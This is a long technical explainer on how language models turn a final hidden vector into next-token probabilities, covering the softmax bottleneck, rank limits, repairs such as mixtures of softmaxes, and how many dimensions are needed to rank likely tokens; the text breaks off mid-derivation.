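# How large language models encode next-token distributions, and how many dimensions they need to do it

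## From the final vector to next-token probabilities

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and similar pieces of text, all from a fixed vocabulary that the developer chooses before training. Given some text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling step picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Current vocabularies contain well over 100,000 tokens, yet the model computes all of those probabilities from a single vector of several thousand numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, have not settled how that vector encodes the distribution or how many of its dimensions the encoding requires.

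Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, called its embedding, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at each token position and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector is the sum of the token's embedding and every layer's output. The number of entries in it is the model's width, d. The stream only carries results from earlier layers to later ones, so information about the next token has to share the space with whatever else the layers pass on.

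Before the output step, most models normalise the final vector. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Those constants can be folded into the next matrix, so RMSNorm in effect gives the vector a fixed length and keeps its direction. This removes one of the d degrees of freedom, which hardly matters when d is in the thousands. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their account for similar reasons.

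Call the normalised vector h. The model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row of d numbers for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The product z = Wh is a list of V scores, the logits. Each logit is the dot product of one token's row with h, so a token scores highly when h is long in the direction of its row. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

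Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one.

This last step is linear up to the softmax, so we can make exact statements about it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note for interpretability researchers, points out that a change to the stream at a middle layer passes through later normalisations and non-linear layers before it reaches the output, so its effect on the logits need not be a simple function of the change. The geometry below therefore covers only h and W.

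### Four tokens, two dimensions

This example uses a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, and omits normalisation. Given the text "She poured a cup of", the layers produce the final vector h = (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 71.8% |
| coffee | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 26.4% |
| the | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
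| runs | (0, −1) | −1 | 0.37 | 1.3% |

The logit for "tea" is 1×2 + 1×1 = 3, and the other logits are computed the same way. The exponentials sum to 27.98, and dividing each one by that sum gives the probabilities in the last column.

Adding 5 to every logit gives 8, 7, 3 and 4 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential and their sum grow by the same factor, e⁵. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so one of the V logits is redundant. Subtracting the last logit from all of them fixes it at zero and leaves V − 1 free numbers. A width of V − 1, or three for four tokens, is therefore enough to represent every distribution that gives each token a nonzero probability. Softmax can approach a probability of zero but never reach it. In one model that achieves this, the first V − 1 rows of W each pick out the matching entry of h, and the last row is all zeros.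 The i-th entry of h is then log(pᵢ / p_V), where p_V is the probability of the last token.

The example has only two, and the missing dimension has a price. Every logit vector the model can produce has the form

h₁ × (1, 1, −1, 0) + h₂ × (1, 0, 0, −1)

which is a flat plane inside a four-dimensional space. Some algebra turns this into a condition on the probabilities themselves: in every distribution the model can output, the square of p(tea) × p(runs) equals p(coffee)³ × p(the). A distribution of 40% tea, 40% coffee, 10% "the" and 10% "runs" breaks that condition (0.0016 on one side, 0.0064 on the other), so no choice of h will produce it. Training could change W and so obtain a different plane, but it would still be a plane.

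The same holds at full size, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) prove in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. W has d columns, so its rank is at most d, and the logits lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, no matter how complex the network that computes h is. The possible distributions over the vocabulary form a space of V − 1 dimensions. When d is less than V − 1, the model cannot produce most of these distributions, a limit that researchers call the softmax bottleneck.

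### One dimension per logit, or a shared code

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Gibson described a tiny network that learned to output distributions over a vocabulary much larger than its width, apparently using a compact hash code. Full-size models could in theory use one dimension for each logit, assuming their widths are now approaching their vocabulary sizes, but they would still have incentives to use fewer. The question is whether they do.

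Here, "one dimension per logit" means that for every token, the model can move h in a direction that changes that token's logit and no other, apart from a shift common to all logits. The construction with V − 1 dimensions has this property. No smaller width can have it, because combining these directions would produce every possible set of logit differences, and those sets form a space of V − 1 dimensions.

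An encoding is compact if removing everything in h outside some subspace of r dimensions, with r far below V, changes the model's next-token distributions by less than a stated tolerance on the text of interest. The definition needs a tolerance because almost any trained matrix has full rank if every tiny component counts, so a count of dimensions means little without a stated error. In a compact encoding, the logits cannot all move independently. In the small example above, increasing h₁ raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" together and lowers the logit of "the".

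Both definitions use directions and subspaces rather than individual entries of h because the entries have no fixed meaning. If we multiply h by any invertible matrix M and replace W with WM⁻¹, every logit stays the same. Elhage and colleagues make a version of this point when they say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that we could rotate it, along with all the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behavior. So we can't infer which encoding the model uses from the fact that no single entry of h tracks a single token.

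Discussions of the subject tend to conflate three questions: how many dimensions a model needs, how many a trained model uses, and whether people can interpret the code. The first is a mathematical question once the distributions and the tolerance are fixed. The second requires measurement. Even if a proof showed that 500 dimensions suffice, a trained model could use many more, since nothing guarantees that training favors the most compact code, let alone finds it. The third remains open even after the dimensions have been counted, because the count doesn't show what any of them represent. A model with one dimension per logit would be easy to interpret at the output, because each dimension would correspond to one token. A compact code might be harder to interpret. It might group tokens by grammar or meaning, follow a discrete scheme that someone could write down, or have no description shorter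 than W itself.

### Are widths approaching vocabulary sizes?

The premise is easy to check for models with published configurations. The table takes the widths of GPT-3, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 from a list compiled by Lockwood. GPT-2's public configuration sets a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and GPT-3 kept that vocabulary. Llama 3.1's configuration sets a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The 2026 rows cover two families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For the DeepSeek family, the widths come from the developer's own report, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which also says that the vocabulary stays at the 128K of DeepSeek-V3. The exact count of 129,280 comes from the configuration file as quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, both numbers come from the configuration as quoted on SemiAnalysis'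 *Kimi K3* page, and they agree with Moonshot's *Kimi K3* model card.

| Model | Year | Width d | Vocabulary V | V/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2019 | 768 | 50,257 | 65 |
| GPT-3 175B | 2020 | 12,288 | 50,257 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 16,384 | 128,256 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 7,168 | 128K | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 4,096 | 129,280 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 7,168 | 129,280 | 18 |
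| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 7,168 | 163,840 | 23 |

The ratio fell steeply between GPT-2 small and GPT-3, though the drop is exaggerated because GPT-2 small is the smallest model in its family. The ratio is not falling now, and every later model in the table has a higher ratio than GPT-3. If "approaching" is read generously as within a factor of ten, GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B qualify, but the 2026 models do not.

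This seems to be because vocabularies have grown, from about 50,000 tokens to between 128,000 and 164,000, while widths have stopped growing with model size. The DeepSeek and Kimi models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Developers can therefore add parameters by adding experts, without increasing the width. An earlier Kimi model from Moonshot had 1 trillion parameters and 384 experts per layer, according to the *Kimi-K2.5* model card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 routed experts, with the same width and vocabulary. DeepSeek likewise went from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters at a constant width of 7,168. Llama 3.1 405B, which has no such experts, is more than twice as wide as either of these much larger models.

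Two families are a small sample of a year's releases, and others could differ. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. The main attention change that Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* is a new mechanism in 24 of its 93 layers, which does not directly affect either number.

More seriously, "width" has become ambiguous. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the single running vector with four parallel ones, a design from an earlier DeepSeek-AI paper, *mHC* (2025). Each layer takes as input a weighted combination of the four, which is only d numbers long, and adds its output back to all four with different weights. A small matrix mixes the four between layers. For the Pro model, the stream holds 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 numbers at each position. The premise still fails, because the number of columns in W limits the logits. If the model merges the four vectors into one before the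 unembedding, the limit is still 7,168. Even if W took all 28,672 numbers as input, the vocabulary would be 4.5 times larger than that, close to GPT-3's ratio in 2020.

Kimi K3 changes the same part of the architecture differently. Raschka explains that it replaces the plain running sum with connections between layers across the stack, using attention scores to weight each earlier contribution. Neither design changes the algebra of the final step, but both make it harder to trace how h was computed. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to several.

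The choice between the two encodings is less open than the premise suggests, because no model in the table can give every token its own direction. A model could reserve directions for its most common tokens and let the rest share, but each reserved direction leaves one fewer dimension for the other tokens. If Kimi K3 reserved directions for 7,000 tokens, the remaining 156,840 would share about 168 dimensions. The open questions for these models are how far below d the encoding's dimension is and what kind of code it uses.

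Developers of closed models mostly do not publish widths, but the subspace limit offers a way to measure them from outside. If all of a model's outputs lie in a d-dimensional subspace, one can find d by collecting full output distributions until new ones stop adding dimensions, then counting the dimensions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the public interface to confirm widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's ada and babbage, and recovered the whole output matrix of both for under $20. They also recovered the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, then a widely used commercial model.

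Finlayson and colleagues independently studied gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 output distributions in February 2024 and found that these spanned between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, partly because developers like powers of two and partly because corrupted outputs can only raise the count. OpenAI's vocabularies at the time held over 100,000 tokens, so V/d was above 21 even if the width was 4,650. This is one closed model from 2024, and a developer may since have built a far wider one, but nothing in these measurements suggests that closed models were closer to one dimension per logit than open ones.

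## What it takes to represent every distribution exactly

All the models in the table above have far fewer than the V − 1 dimensions that would cover every distribution, but that may not matter. A language model only has to produce the distributions that occur in text, and in ordinary text "tea", "the" and "runs" are rarely equally likely to come next. The number of dimensions a model needs therefore depends on how many those distributions span. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a question about the rank of a matrix.

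### The rank theorem

Suppose we knew the true next-token distribution after each of N contexts. Let A be the matrix of their log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. The rank of A is the largest number of rows we can pick such that none is a weighted sum of the others. Yang and colleagues prove that if d < rank(A) − 1, the model gives the wrong distribution for at least one context, whatever its layers compute.

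Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, found a shorter proof than the original. In matrix form it runs as follows:

1. The model's log-probability for token j in context i is hᵢ·wⱼ − log Zᵢ, where wⱼ is the token's row of W and Zᵢ is the sum of exponentials that softmax divides by.
2. The terms hᵢ·wⱼ form a matrix product with inner dimension d, so their matrix has rank at most d.
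3. The terms log Zᵢ are constant along each row, so their matrix has rank at most 1.
4. The rank of a difference is at most the sum of the ranks. The model's matrix therefore has rank at most d + 1, and if A has a higher rank, the two must differ in some row.

The proof rests on these premises:

- Every true probability is above zero. Otherwise its logarithm would be infinite and A would not exist.
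- The set of contexts is finite. This costs nothing, because an infinite set contains finite ones and the theorem applies to those.
- The logits come from one vector and one matrix. If the model also adds a learned constant to each token's logit, the limit rises by at most one.
- "Wrong" means not exactly equal, by any margin.
- The rank of A exceeds d + 1. The theorem does not establish this for any language.

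Conversely, if the layers can map each context to any vector, a width of rank(A) is always enough, and rank(A) − 1 is sometimes enough.

The theorem does not quantify the error. The contexts that a model gets exactly right have rows that span at most d + 1 dimensions, so a model of width 7,168 might well be wrong almost everywhere. But every real model is slightly wrong almost everywhere, if only because it learned from a finite sample. We need to know when the restriction causes noticeable errors.

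### Four words in a plane

*Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) gives an example with four ordinary words. A jester debates whether to bow first to the woman or to the king, and the sentence stops just before his choice. Most of the probability for the next word should go to "woman" and "king", and little to "queen" and "man".

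Trained embeddings tend to place analogous pairs of words at similar offsets from each other. Suppose the offsets match exactly:

w(king) − w(queen) = w(man) − w(woman)

Then w(king) + w(woman) = w(queen) + w(man). Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives

z(king) + z(woman) = z(queen) + z(man)

"King" and "woman" therefore cannot both have higher logits than both "queen" and "man", because the left side would then be larger than the right. In terms of probabilities, p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man).

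Suppose the target is 45% each for "king" and "woman" and 5% each for the other two words, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. The two products are 0.2025 and 0.0025, so no h can produce this distribution. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (Ganea, Gelly and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best h under this loss yields the most even distribution whose average embedding equals the target's. Here that average is the centre of the parallelogram, so the best h gives each word 25%. The resulting cross-entropy is 1.39 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), against 1.02 for the target itself.

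The model fails only when the two likely words are at opposite corners of the parallelogram. If they share an edge, as "king" and "queen" do, both products are 0.45 × 0.05 and the model can match the target exactly.

Increasing the width does not help as long as the four embeddings stay in one plane. A model with three or more dimensions could place them so that they don't share a plane, but Chang and McCallum argue that training pulls them into this arrangement, because contexts that favor "queen" over "king" also favor "woman" over "man" to a similar degree. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) points to a related cause, the use of the same output embedding for a token in every context. The failure therefore results from tokens sharing directions, and it can occur far below the scale at which the rank theorem applies.

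In trained models the parallelogram is only approximate. If w(king) + w(woman) differs from w(queen) + w(man) by a small vector ε, the two sums of logits differ by h·ε, which is at most the length of h times the length of ε. In Chang and McCallum's example, h has length 20 and ε has length 0.01, so the gap is at most 0.2. The target above needs a gap of ln(0.2025 / 0.0025), or about 4.4. With h at length 20, ε would need a length of at least 0.22, even if it pointed in the same direction as h.

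To test how close the embeddings come to exact linear dependence in practice, they compared sets of related words with random sets in five models, the widest with 4,096 dimensions. The embeddings of analogous words, and of similar words in general, were closer to linear dependence than those of random words. The effect was not reliably smaller in larger models.

They also tested whether GPT-2 small could learn to avoid the problem. They trained it further on template sentences that name two words and end with one of them, then tested it on new pairs. In one sentence, the speaker mentions visits to Paris and Germany, and the model has to predict which was the speaker's favorite. The ordinary model gave Paris 89.3%, France 4.5% and Germany 3.3%, so France outranked Germany even though the sentence never names France. On diagonal pairs in the validation set, the ordinary model's perplexity (the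 exponential of cross-entropy, so lower is better) was 2.30, compared with 1.75 for a version that averages three softmaxes. On edge pairs the gap was smaller, 2.11 against 1.87. They froze W to stop the model from memorising word pairs, which also stopped it from moving the embeddings out of the plane. They wrote the templates to trigger the failure, so the results do not measure how often it matters in ordinary text.

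### Exact rank and effective rank

Whether the rank theorem applies to a given model depends on the rank of A for natural language. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that this rank is high. They doubt that anyone could prove it, since nobody has access to the true distribution, but they give three reasons to believe it. First, language depends heavily on context. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. Second, if A had low rank, a few hundred basic distributions would generate all the others by weighted sums, and they know of no such set in linguistics. Third, their own high-rank model did better than the low-rank models they compared it with.

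The first two reasons seem weak. Context dependence requires h to vary, but one direction is enough to separate politics from history. The basic directions also don't have to match any concept linguists have named. The third reason relies on the success of a particular repair, which could have other explanations.

A bigger problem is that exact rank ignores size. Consider four tokens in four contexts, two about drinks and two about tools:

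| Context | tea | coffee | hammer | nail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, 1 | 45.5% | 44.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Drinks, 2 | 44.5% | 45.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Tools, 1 | 5% | 5% | 45.5% | 44.5% |
| Tools, 2 | 5% | 5% | 44.5% | 45.5% |

Replacing each 45.5% and 44.5% with 45% leaves only two different rows. The matrix of log-probabilities then has rank 2, and a width of one is enough, because h can point one way for drinks and the other way for tools. With the half-point differences, the rank is 4 and, by the theorem, the width must be at least three. That is V − 1, the width that one dimension per logit requires. If the half-point differences are sampling noise, that noise has raised the required width from one to three.

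The half-points barely change the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. Without the half-points, the singular values are 7.59, 4.39, 0 and 0. With them, they are 7.59, 4.39, 0.02 and 0.02. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the smallest squared error of any rank-r approximation is the sum of the squares of the singular values after the r-th. Keeping two directions here leaves an error of about 0.001 out of a total of 77. If that error is tolerable, the effective rank is 2. A model of width one that outputs 45% for both words in the likely pair increases cross-entropy by less than 0.0001 nats per token.

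Any matrix estimated from finite text contains this kind of noise, so we should expect its exact rank to be as high as its shape allows, whatever the language is like.

Effective rank needs a measure of error, and the squared error of log-probabilities is a poor one because, as Ganea and colleagues point out, it puts most weight on unlikely tokens. Suppose a token has a true probability of one in a billion and the model gives it one in a million. The squared log error is 47.7. If another token has a true probability of 50% and the model gives it 25%, the squared log error is 0.48, about a hundred times smaller. But the first mistake increases cross-entropy by only about a millionth of a nat, while the second increases it by about 0.14, if the other tokens absorb the difference in proportion. Nearly all tokens in a modern vocabulary are close to impossible in any given context, so most entries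 of A are log-probabilities of very unlikely tokens. No practical amount of text would be enough to determine whether such a token has a probability of one in a billion or one in a trillion, yet the choice affects the rank of A and most of its singular values.

Low effective rank can mislead in the other direction too, by hiding failures in rare contexts. If a surname is likely in only one context in a million, dropping it adds almost nothing to the total squared error. An approximation that drops it can therefore be excellent on average and still fail completely in the contexts where the name is likely. How fast the singular values of real text fall off is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

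### Attempts to repair the softmax

Yang and colleagues proposed a mixture of softmaxes. The model computes K vectors for each context instead of one, passes each through W and softmax, and takes a weighted average of the resulting probabilities. The logarithm of such an average is not linear in the vectors, so step 2 of the proof no longer applies. Averaging the vectors before the softmax would not work, because that would produce a single vector of length d again.

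A mixture of two softmaxes can represent the target distribution in the parallelogram example. One softmax gives "king" 89.7%, "woman" 0.3% and the other two words 5% each. The other swaps the probabilities of "king" and "woman". Both satisfy the product rule, and their average gives the target probabilities of 45% each for "king" and "woman" and 5% each for the other two words.

On Penn Treebank, a small collection of text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the log-probabilities of an ordinary recurrent model of width 400 had rank 400. Those of a mixture of 15 softmaxes with width 280 had rank 9,981. Perplexity fell from 58.62 with three components to 55.97 with 15, then rose slightly with 20. The rank of 9,981 counts every singular value above rounding error, so it is an exact rank with all the weaknesses just described. However, the mixture's singular values were reportedly mostly much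 larger than those of the ordinary model.

As a control, they trained models to predict single characters. With only a few dozen possible outputs and hundreds of dimensions, the rank limit does not apply, and the mixture brought no gain. This result fits the rank theory, but it fits Chang and McCallum's account equally well, because a few dozen embeddings in hundreds of dimensions need not be linearly dependent.

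Kanai and colleagues looked for a cheaper fix. The log-probabilities stay in a small subspace because the logarithm undoes the exponential, so they multiplied each exponential by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function of the same logit. They called the result sigsoftmax, and it needs no new parameters. Ganea and colleagues went further and learned the function: an increasing curve of 100,000 straight segments that the model applies to every logit. They compared the options on Penn Treebank with the same recurrent network underneath:

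| Output layer | Test perplexity | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.37 | about 60 |
| Learned curve | 57.25 | about 70 |
| Mixture of 15 softmaxes | 56.43 | about 150 |
| Mixture plus learned curve | 56.02 | about 220 |

They left sigsoftmax out because it had shown no significant gain over softmax. The parallelogram suggests why applying a curve to the logits helps less than using a mixture. An increasing curve keeps the logits in the same order, so if "king" and "woman" cannot both outrank "queen" and "man" before the curve is applied, they cannot afterward.

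The gains were smaller on transformers. When Chang and McCallum continued training GPT-2 small on web text, perplexity was 18.72 with softmax, 18.63 with sigsoftmax and 18.63 with a mixture of three softmaxes. The mixture also raised the running time per batch from 84 to 130 milliseconds. On GPT-2 medium, sigsoftmax did worse than softmax. Chang and McCallum's own extension of the mixture, which also draws on earlier layers and positions, reached 18.29 on the small model, with larger gains in contexts where it predicted several distinct kinds of word. All these models started from weights already fully trained with an ordinary softmax, so the comparison may understate what a mixture trained from scratch could do. Chang and McCallum also cite Parthiban and colleagues (2021), who concluded that the rank theory is not enough to explain the mixture's gains.

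Developers mostly did not adopt any of this. In 2022, Chang and McCallum described the single-vector softmax as nearly universal. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues observed in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) that rank had not been at the forefront of model development. The theorem is still in use, and *MultiHashFormer* (2026), which describes a hash-based language model, restates it in an appendix. Developers most likely passed over these methods because a mixture of K softmaxes multiplies the output layer's computation by K, and adding ordinary parameters might bring the same gain.

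### Why discarding unlikely tokens helps

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the repairs may also have seemed unnecessary because people rarely sample from the model's full distribution when they generate text. Instead, they discard the tokens below some probability threshold and sample from the rest, which is called truncation sampling.

Suppose the model never underestimates a token by more than a factor of e^δ, so that its probability for every token is at least e^(−δ) times the true one. If token i is impossible, the other tokens' true probabilities sum to 1, so the model gives them at least e^(−δ) in total. That leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for token i, so discarding every token at or below this threshold removes all the impossible ones. Finlayson and colleagues connect this to the bottleneck by treating the model's matrix as a low-rank approximation of A that is accurate enough to keep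 δ small.

The argument shows why a threshold is a sensible kind of rule, but it does not justify the thresholds used in practice. A threshold of 0.2% is safe only if the model underestimates no token by more than about 0.2% of its true probability, which no real model achieves. Without further assumptions, the only bound the paper derives on δ comes from the model's least likely token. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that bound gives a threshold of at least 99.999%. The argument also assumes that some tokens have a true probability of zero, which the rank theorem rules out.

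A threshold also can't fix the error in the parallelogram example, where all four words have a probability of 25%. Finlayson and colleagues designed a second method for such errors. If training has minimised cross-entropy, the model's distribution and the true one have the same average embedding. A token must then be possible if every distribution with that average gives it a nonzero probability. Their method combines this test with a threshold and can reject a token while keeping a less likely one.

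In trials with GPT-2, human raters preferred the method's output to that of the matching threshold method by 43% to 38% at one setting and 48% to 47% at another. Its scores on an automatic comparison with human text rose as it used more of the directions in W, which the paper presents as direct evidence that the bottleneck causes real errors. But the method is slow, and for some prompts a version of it accepts no token. The parallelogram shows how this can happen. An output of 25% each is consistent with a true distribution split evenly between "king" and "woman", or between "queen" and "man", so the average embedding doesn't guarantee that any one of the four has a nonzero true probability.

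Truncation removes the tokens that dominate A. Sampling this way never uses the relative probabilities in the discarded tail, so dimensions needed only to represent the tail have little effect on the generated text. If only the probabilities of likely tokens must be correct, the required width can be far smaller than rank(A).

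## The fewest dimensions that get the likely tokens right

Greedy decoding always outputs the most likely token, so the model only has to rank that token first, not get the probabilities right. Two dimensions are enough for this, however large the vocabulary is.

### One top token

In two dimensions, the V rows of W can be equally spaced around a circle of radius one, with row j at (cos(2πj/V), sin(2πj/V)). The layers can then make token j the most likely by outputting h = s·wⱼ, a vector of length s in the direction of row j. The logit of token j is s, and the logit of any other token is s times the cosine of the angle between its row and row j, which is smaller. Increasing s from zero raises the probability of token j from 1/V towards one, so the model can choose that probability as well as the token. If normalisation fixes the length of h, the model can still vary s by using a third dimension,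 which W ignores, to make up the rest of the length.

*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) uses such a two-dimensional output as one step in a larger construction. Godey and Artzi's *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) makes the same point about greedy decoding.

This arrangement needs very precise arithmetic. The two nearest neighbours of token j have a logit of s·cos(2π/V), which is about s·(1 − 2π²/V²). With 50,000 tokens, 2π²/V² is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so a lead of 10 over the neighbours requires s to be about 1.3 × 10⁹. Models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, commonly in float16 or bfloat16. Float16 cannot hold a number above 65,504. Bfloat16 can hold much larger numbers but keeps only eight significant binary digits, so it would round many neighbouring rows to identical values. Even 32-bit arithmetic fails, because the numbers it can represent around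 1.3 × 10⁹ are 128 apart, which is too coarse to preserve a lead of 10. Scaling up W instead of h doesn't help, since the logits are the same.

The circle also determines almost all of the ranking below the top token. The runner-up is always one of the top token's neighbours, so only 50,000 of the 1.25 billion possible pairs of tokens can be the top two. This limit comes partly from having only two dimensions, whatever the arrangement. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) gives an example with four tokens, which have 24 possible rankings. A width of two allows at most 12 of them, and W determines which ones.

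### Tokens that can never come first

The circle works because every row is a corner of the polygon that the rows form. Other choices of W can make a token unreachable. In the four-token example at the start, "coffee" had the row (1, 0). If training moved that row to (0, 0), it would be the average of the rows for "tea", "the" and "runs". The logit for "coffee" would then always be the average of the other three logits. An average can't be larger than all the numbers that go into it, so no h would put "coffee" first.

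The same is true of any token whose row lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) showed in *Stolen Probability* that the probabilities of words on the hull limit the probability of a word inside it. They found evidence of this in small recurrent language models, but the effect began to weaken as they raised the width to 200.

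Grivas and colleagues then looked for unreachable tokens in models that people used. Token t can score highest if some h satisfies (wᵢ − wₜ)·h < 0 for every other token i. Linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities, either finds such an h or proves that none exists. It was too slow to run on whole vocabularies, so they tried a quicker search first. The search starts with h = wₜ. If another token scores highest, the search reflects h across the plane on which that token and t score equally. It repeats this until t scores highest or it reaches a step limit. They used linear programming only on the tokens for which the search found no suitable h.

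Thirteen of the 150 models tested had unreachable tokens. All 13 were among the 143 translation models and came from a single collection with a width of 512. The seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had none. The unreachable tokens were mostly stray characters and other tokeniser artefacts, and only two were word stems, so the effect on translations was probably negligible.

Those models are old now, and most are narrow. Greater width should make unreachable tokens rarer. For a random W with 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expected none beyond a width of about 30. But a trained W can have more unreachable tokens than a random one, since those 13 models had some at a width of 512.

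### Any set of k tokens

Text often has several plausible continuations, so it is more useful to require that the model can put any k tokens above all the rest. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) proves that this takes 2k dimensions, however large the vocabulary. More precisely, if the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens, a model can get arbitrarily close to the uniform distribution over every possible set of k tokens if and only if its width is at least 2k.

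The construction that achieves this is a classical one. Give each token j its own number tⱼ, and let its row of W be

(tⱼ, tⱼ², tⱼ³, …, tⱼ²ᵏ)

These points lie on what geometers call the moment curve, and their convex hull is a cyclic polytope. The logit h·wⱼ is now a polynomial in tⱼ whose coefficients are the entries of h, so choosing h means choosing a polynomial of degree 2k or less. For a set S of k tokens, start from

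r(t) = ∏ (t − tᵢ)², with one factor for each token i in S

The squares make r(t) zero at the chosen tokens and positive at all the others. Let h hold the coefficients of −r(t) except the constant term, which would only shift every logit by the same amount. The chosen tokens then tie for the highest logit, and multiplying h by a large number pushes the probability of every other token towards zero.

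This example uses k = 2, six tokens and a width of four, one less than the width that would cover every distribution. The chosen pair is "coffee" and "juice", so r(t) = (t + 1)²(t − 2)² and h = (−4, 3, 2, −1).

| Token | t | Row of W | r(t) | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | −2 | (−2, 4, −8, 16) | 16 | −12 | 0.0% |
| coffee | −1 | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 49.1% |
| milk | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0.9% |
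| soup | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0.9% |
| juice | 2 | (2, 4, 8, 16) | 0 | 4 | 49.1% |
| water | 3 | (3, 9, 27, 81) | 16 | −12 | 0.0% |

Doubling h brings the pair to 49.98% each. The other 14 pairs work the same way, with the same W and a different h.

The chosen tokens don't have to be equally likely. A polynomial of degree k − 1 can take any k values at the k chosen tokens, so we can find one that equals log pᵢ at each of them and add its coefficients to h, which still needs only 2k dimensions. If we multiply −r(t) by a large enough constant, the tokens outside the set still get almost no probability. A width of 2k is therefore enough to approximate any distribution over any k tokens.

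### Why fewer than 2k dimensions fail

The lower bound follows from Radon's theorem, which states that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. If the width is 2k − 1, the theorem splits any 2k + 1 rows of W into two such groups, and the smaller has at most k rows. Because the hulls overlap, some weighted average of the rows in the smaller group equals a weighted average of the rows in the larger one. For any h, the same weighted averages of the logits are then equal, so the tokens in the smaller group can't all have higher logits than every token in the larger group. If the smaller group has fewer than k tokens, we can add tokens from outside both groups until it has k, provided the vocabulary is large enough. No h gives the resulting k tokens the k highest logits.

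Both of the failures above are instances of this theorem. If one of four points in a plane lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, its token can never come first. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, and the two tokens at the ends of one diagonal, such as "king" and "woman" in the earlier example, can never both outrank the other two. Four dimensions would allow a W that avoids the problem for every pair of words, though training is not guaranteed to find it.

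### The moment curve also runs out of precision

For k = 1 the moment curve is a parabola and has about the same precision problem as the circle, but the problem gets much worse as k grows. Suppose we spread 50,000 tokens evenly between t = −1 and t = 1, so that neighbours are 0.00004 apart. If a token that is not chosen sits directly between two chosen ones, r(t) at that token is 0.00004⁴, or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. With ten chosen tokens, five on each side, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰. Giving the chosen tokens a logit lead of 10 over the middle one would then require multiplying h by more than 10⁸⁰ while keeping the logits accurate to within a few units.

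More accurate arithmetic would not make the scheme practical. As Zucchet and colleagues point out, a very large multiplier also magnifies any error in h, and a trained network will always produce h with some error. For real models, 2k is therefore more useful as a lower bound on the number of dimensions than as a design.

### Random rows

A random W tolerates far more error, and it needs only moderately more dimensions. Suppose we draw every entry of W independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d. Each row then has a length close to one, and two different rows have a dot product of only about 1/√d, so they are nearly perpendicular. Packing more directions than dimensions into a space in this way is known as superposition. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how many tokens such a W can handle:

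1. Choose k tokens and require each of them to have the logit a. When k is smaller than d, many vectors h satisfy this. The shortest of them, the least-norm solution, is a weighted sum of the k rows. Since the rows are almost perpendicular, it is close to a times their plain sum, and its length is about a√k.
2. The row of any other token is independent of this h. Its logit is therefore a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of about a√(k/d).
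3. The largest of V such draws is about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero.
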